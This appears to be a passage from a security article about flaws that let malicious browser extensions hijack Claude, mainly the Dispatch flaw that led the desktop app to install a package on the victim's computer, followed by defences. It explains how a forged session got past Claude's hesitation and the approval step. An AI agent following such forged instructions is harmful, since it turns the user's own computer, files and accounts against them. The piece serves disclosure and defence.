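Claude in Chrome was among the less exposed products, but control of the agent is still serious when the agent can use the victim's email. The payments are a poor measure of severity, since Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic for the same set of results.

Google fixed its flaw in January and Microsoft fixed its own in July. Both flaws have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Claude finding has no CVE entry and rests on Forever Security's own account. Anthropic's payment suggests that it accepted the report, but not that it fixed the problem. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) lists patches from Google and Microsoft and only payments from the others.

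### Dispatch: from the browser to the computer

The November finding went further, because Claude ended up running software on the victim's computer. Dispatch is the feature for sending tasks from a phone to the Claude desktop app. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), it also accepted instructions from any signed-in session on the claude.ai website, even though the site had no visible link to Dispatch. An extension that could run scripts on that site could therefore send instructions to the desktop app as if it were the user.

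Forever Security had Claude install a software package that opened the computer's calculator, a common harmless way to demonstrate an attack. The same access could have been used to steal files or install a back door. Claude hesitated over the unfamiliar package, but the extension could respond to its doubts and approve its requests. Dispatch refuses any action the user doesn't approve within ten minutes, which protects a user who is away from the keyboard only if nobody else can give that approval.

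The attack worked only if the victim was signed in to both the website and the desktop app, Dispatch was turned on, and the computer was awake. It did not use Claude in Chrome, so removing that extension would not have prevented it.

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later but closed the report as a duplicate of something it had found internally. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* said on 30 October that Dispatch was closed to new users but existing ones could "keep using it for now". The researchers wrote in early November that the attack still worked.

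Anthropic had answered three of the five reports by pointing to an earlier one, so it evidently knew about these problems. But the Dispatch flaw still stayed open for almost six months after Forever Security reported it.

### One account, several machines

In *ThisBash Escape*, Forever Security's own account of the Dispatch flaw, Weizman argues that the larger danger comes from linking devices through one account. If an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a malicious extension in their browser at home could send commands through that account to the laptop, which holds the company's source code and cloud credentials.

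Forever Security ran its test on a single computer and described the two-computer case but did not demonstrate it. That case is plausible because Dispatch is designed to carry orders between devices. The company also reports seeing personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at its customers' workplaces.

Weizman adds that Cowork sessions allow "the very same attack". This goes beyond the published evidence, which includes no test of Cowork, though Weizman has announced a follow-up. One important difference is that Dispatch works on the user's computer, whereas a cloud session would not install a malicious package there. A cloud session can still reach connected folders through the open desktop app, but only if the session started on the desktop or is a scheduled task.

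An attacker could still do harm. From the website, users can steer a session that began on the desktop, and a malicious extension could pose as the user there. It might ask for a file from a connected folder, or send Claude to a site where the user has signed in through the built-in browser. On individual plans, Claude can also operate the computer's mouse and keyboard.

So the account widens the harm, though by less than Weizman's comparison with Dispatch implies. Without the link between devices, a bad extension at home could misuse Claude only on that computer. The link may let the extension reach files and logins on another machine if the desktop app is open there, as it often will be for someone who leaves the app running all day.

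### How worried to be

None of the five findings has a known victim. Forever Security reports no real attacks using either BragJack or the Dispatch flaw, and the accounts of the other three describe only demonstrations. However, abuse would be hard to spot because, as TechRadar notes, browser activity and network connections can look normal while Claude follows someone else's instructions.

Most of those who found the flaws also sell security products. Koi's report ends with an offer to show companies how to monitor their extensions, LayerX sells browser security, and Forever Security sells protection for employees' computers. Their commercial interest is a reason to discount phrases such as Koi's "completely controls your browser", but not the flaws themselves. Anthropic confirmed ShadowPrompt and the Dispatch flaw, and said it already knew of ClaudeBleed.

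A better reason for calm is that the attacker needs a malicious extension, and an extension with access to every website can already read the user's mail without Claude. Anthropic made a similar argument in March when it closed the report described in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension* (Hand, 2026) because the attacker already had to be running a program on the victim's computer.

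The argument is weaker for extensions, because Chrome deliberately restricts them. LayerX's test extension had no special permissions and still got into Gmail, Drive and GitHub through Claude. No ordinary extension can install software on a computer by itself, so the Dispatch flaw gave even powerful extensions a new ability. An attacker can also exploit a popular extension, through a compromised update or a security hole, without persuading anyone to install a dubious one.

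### Defences

Updating the extension closes ShadowPrompt, and it is worth doing in any case. It did nothing for the July finding, which outlasted eight updates.

Removing unneeded extensions helps against all four of the other flaws. The Hacker News suggests starting with those that can read or change data on claude.ai. LayerX's test showed that an extension with few permissions can still be harmful, so it is safer to remove any that the user doesn't need or recognise.

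People who can't give up their extensions can create a separate Chrome profile for Claude, since Chrome keeps each profile's extensions and logins apart. The profile should contain Claude in Chrome, the few accounts Claude needs and no other extensions. Borah recommends keeping email, cloud administration and source code out of it. The separation works only if the user also stays signed out of claude.ai in the everyday profile, because the rogue scripts run on that website.

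Manual approval helps most when the approval prompt appears in Chrome's side panel, which another extension can't normally click. It helped much less with Dispatch, where the approval buttons were on a web page the attacker controlled. People who still have Dispatch can turn off its cross-device access, and anyone can close the desktop app when they don't need it. For people who want to keep work and home separate, Anthropic advises using a different Claude account for each, which would also break the path from the home browser to the office laptop.

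A narrow list of allowed sites limits where Claude can carry out a forged command, but doesn't stop the command itself. If the list includes only a supplier's portal and a stock dashboard, a rogue extension can't use Claude's browser to open Gmail. The extension could still send mail through a connector, unless the user has blocked that.
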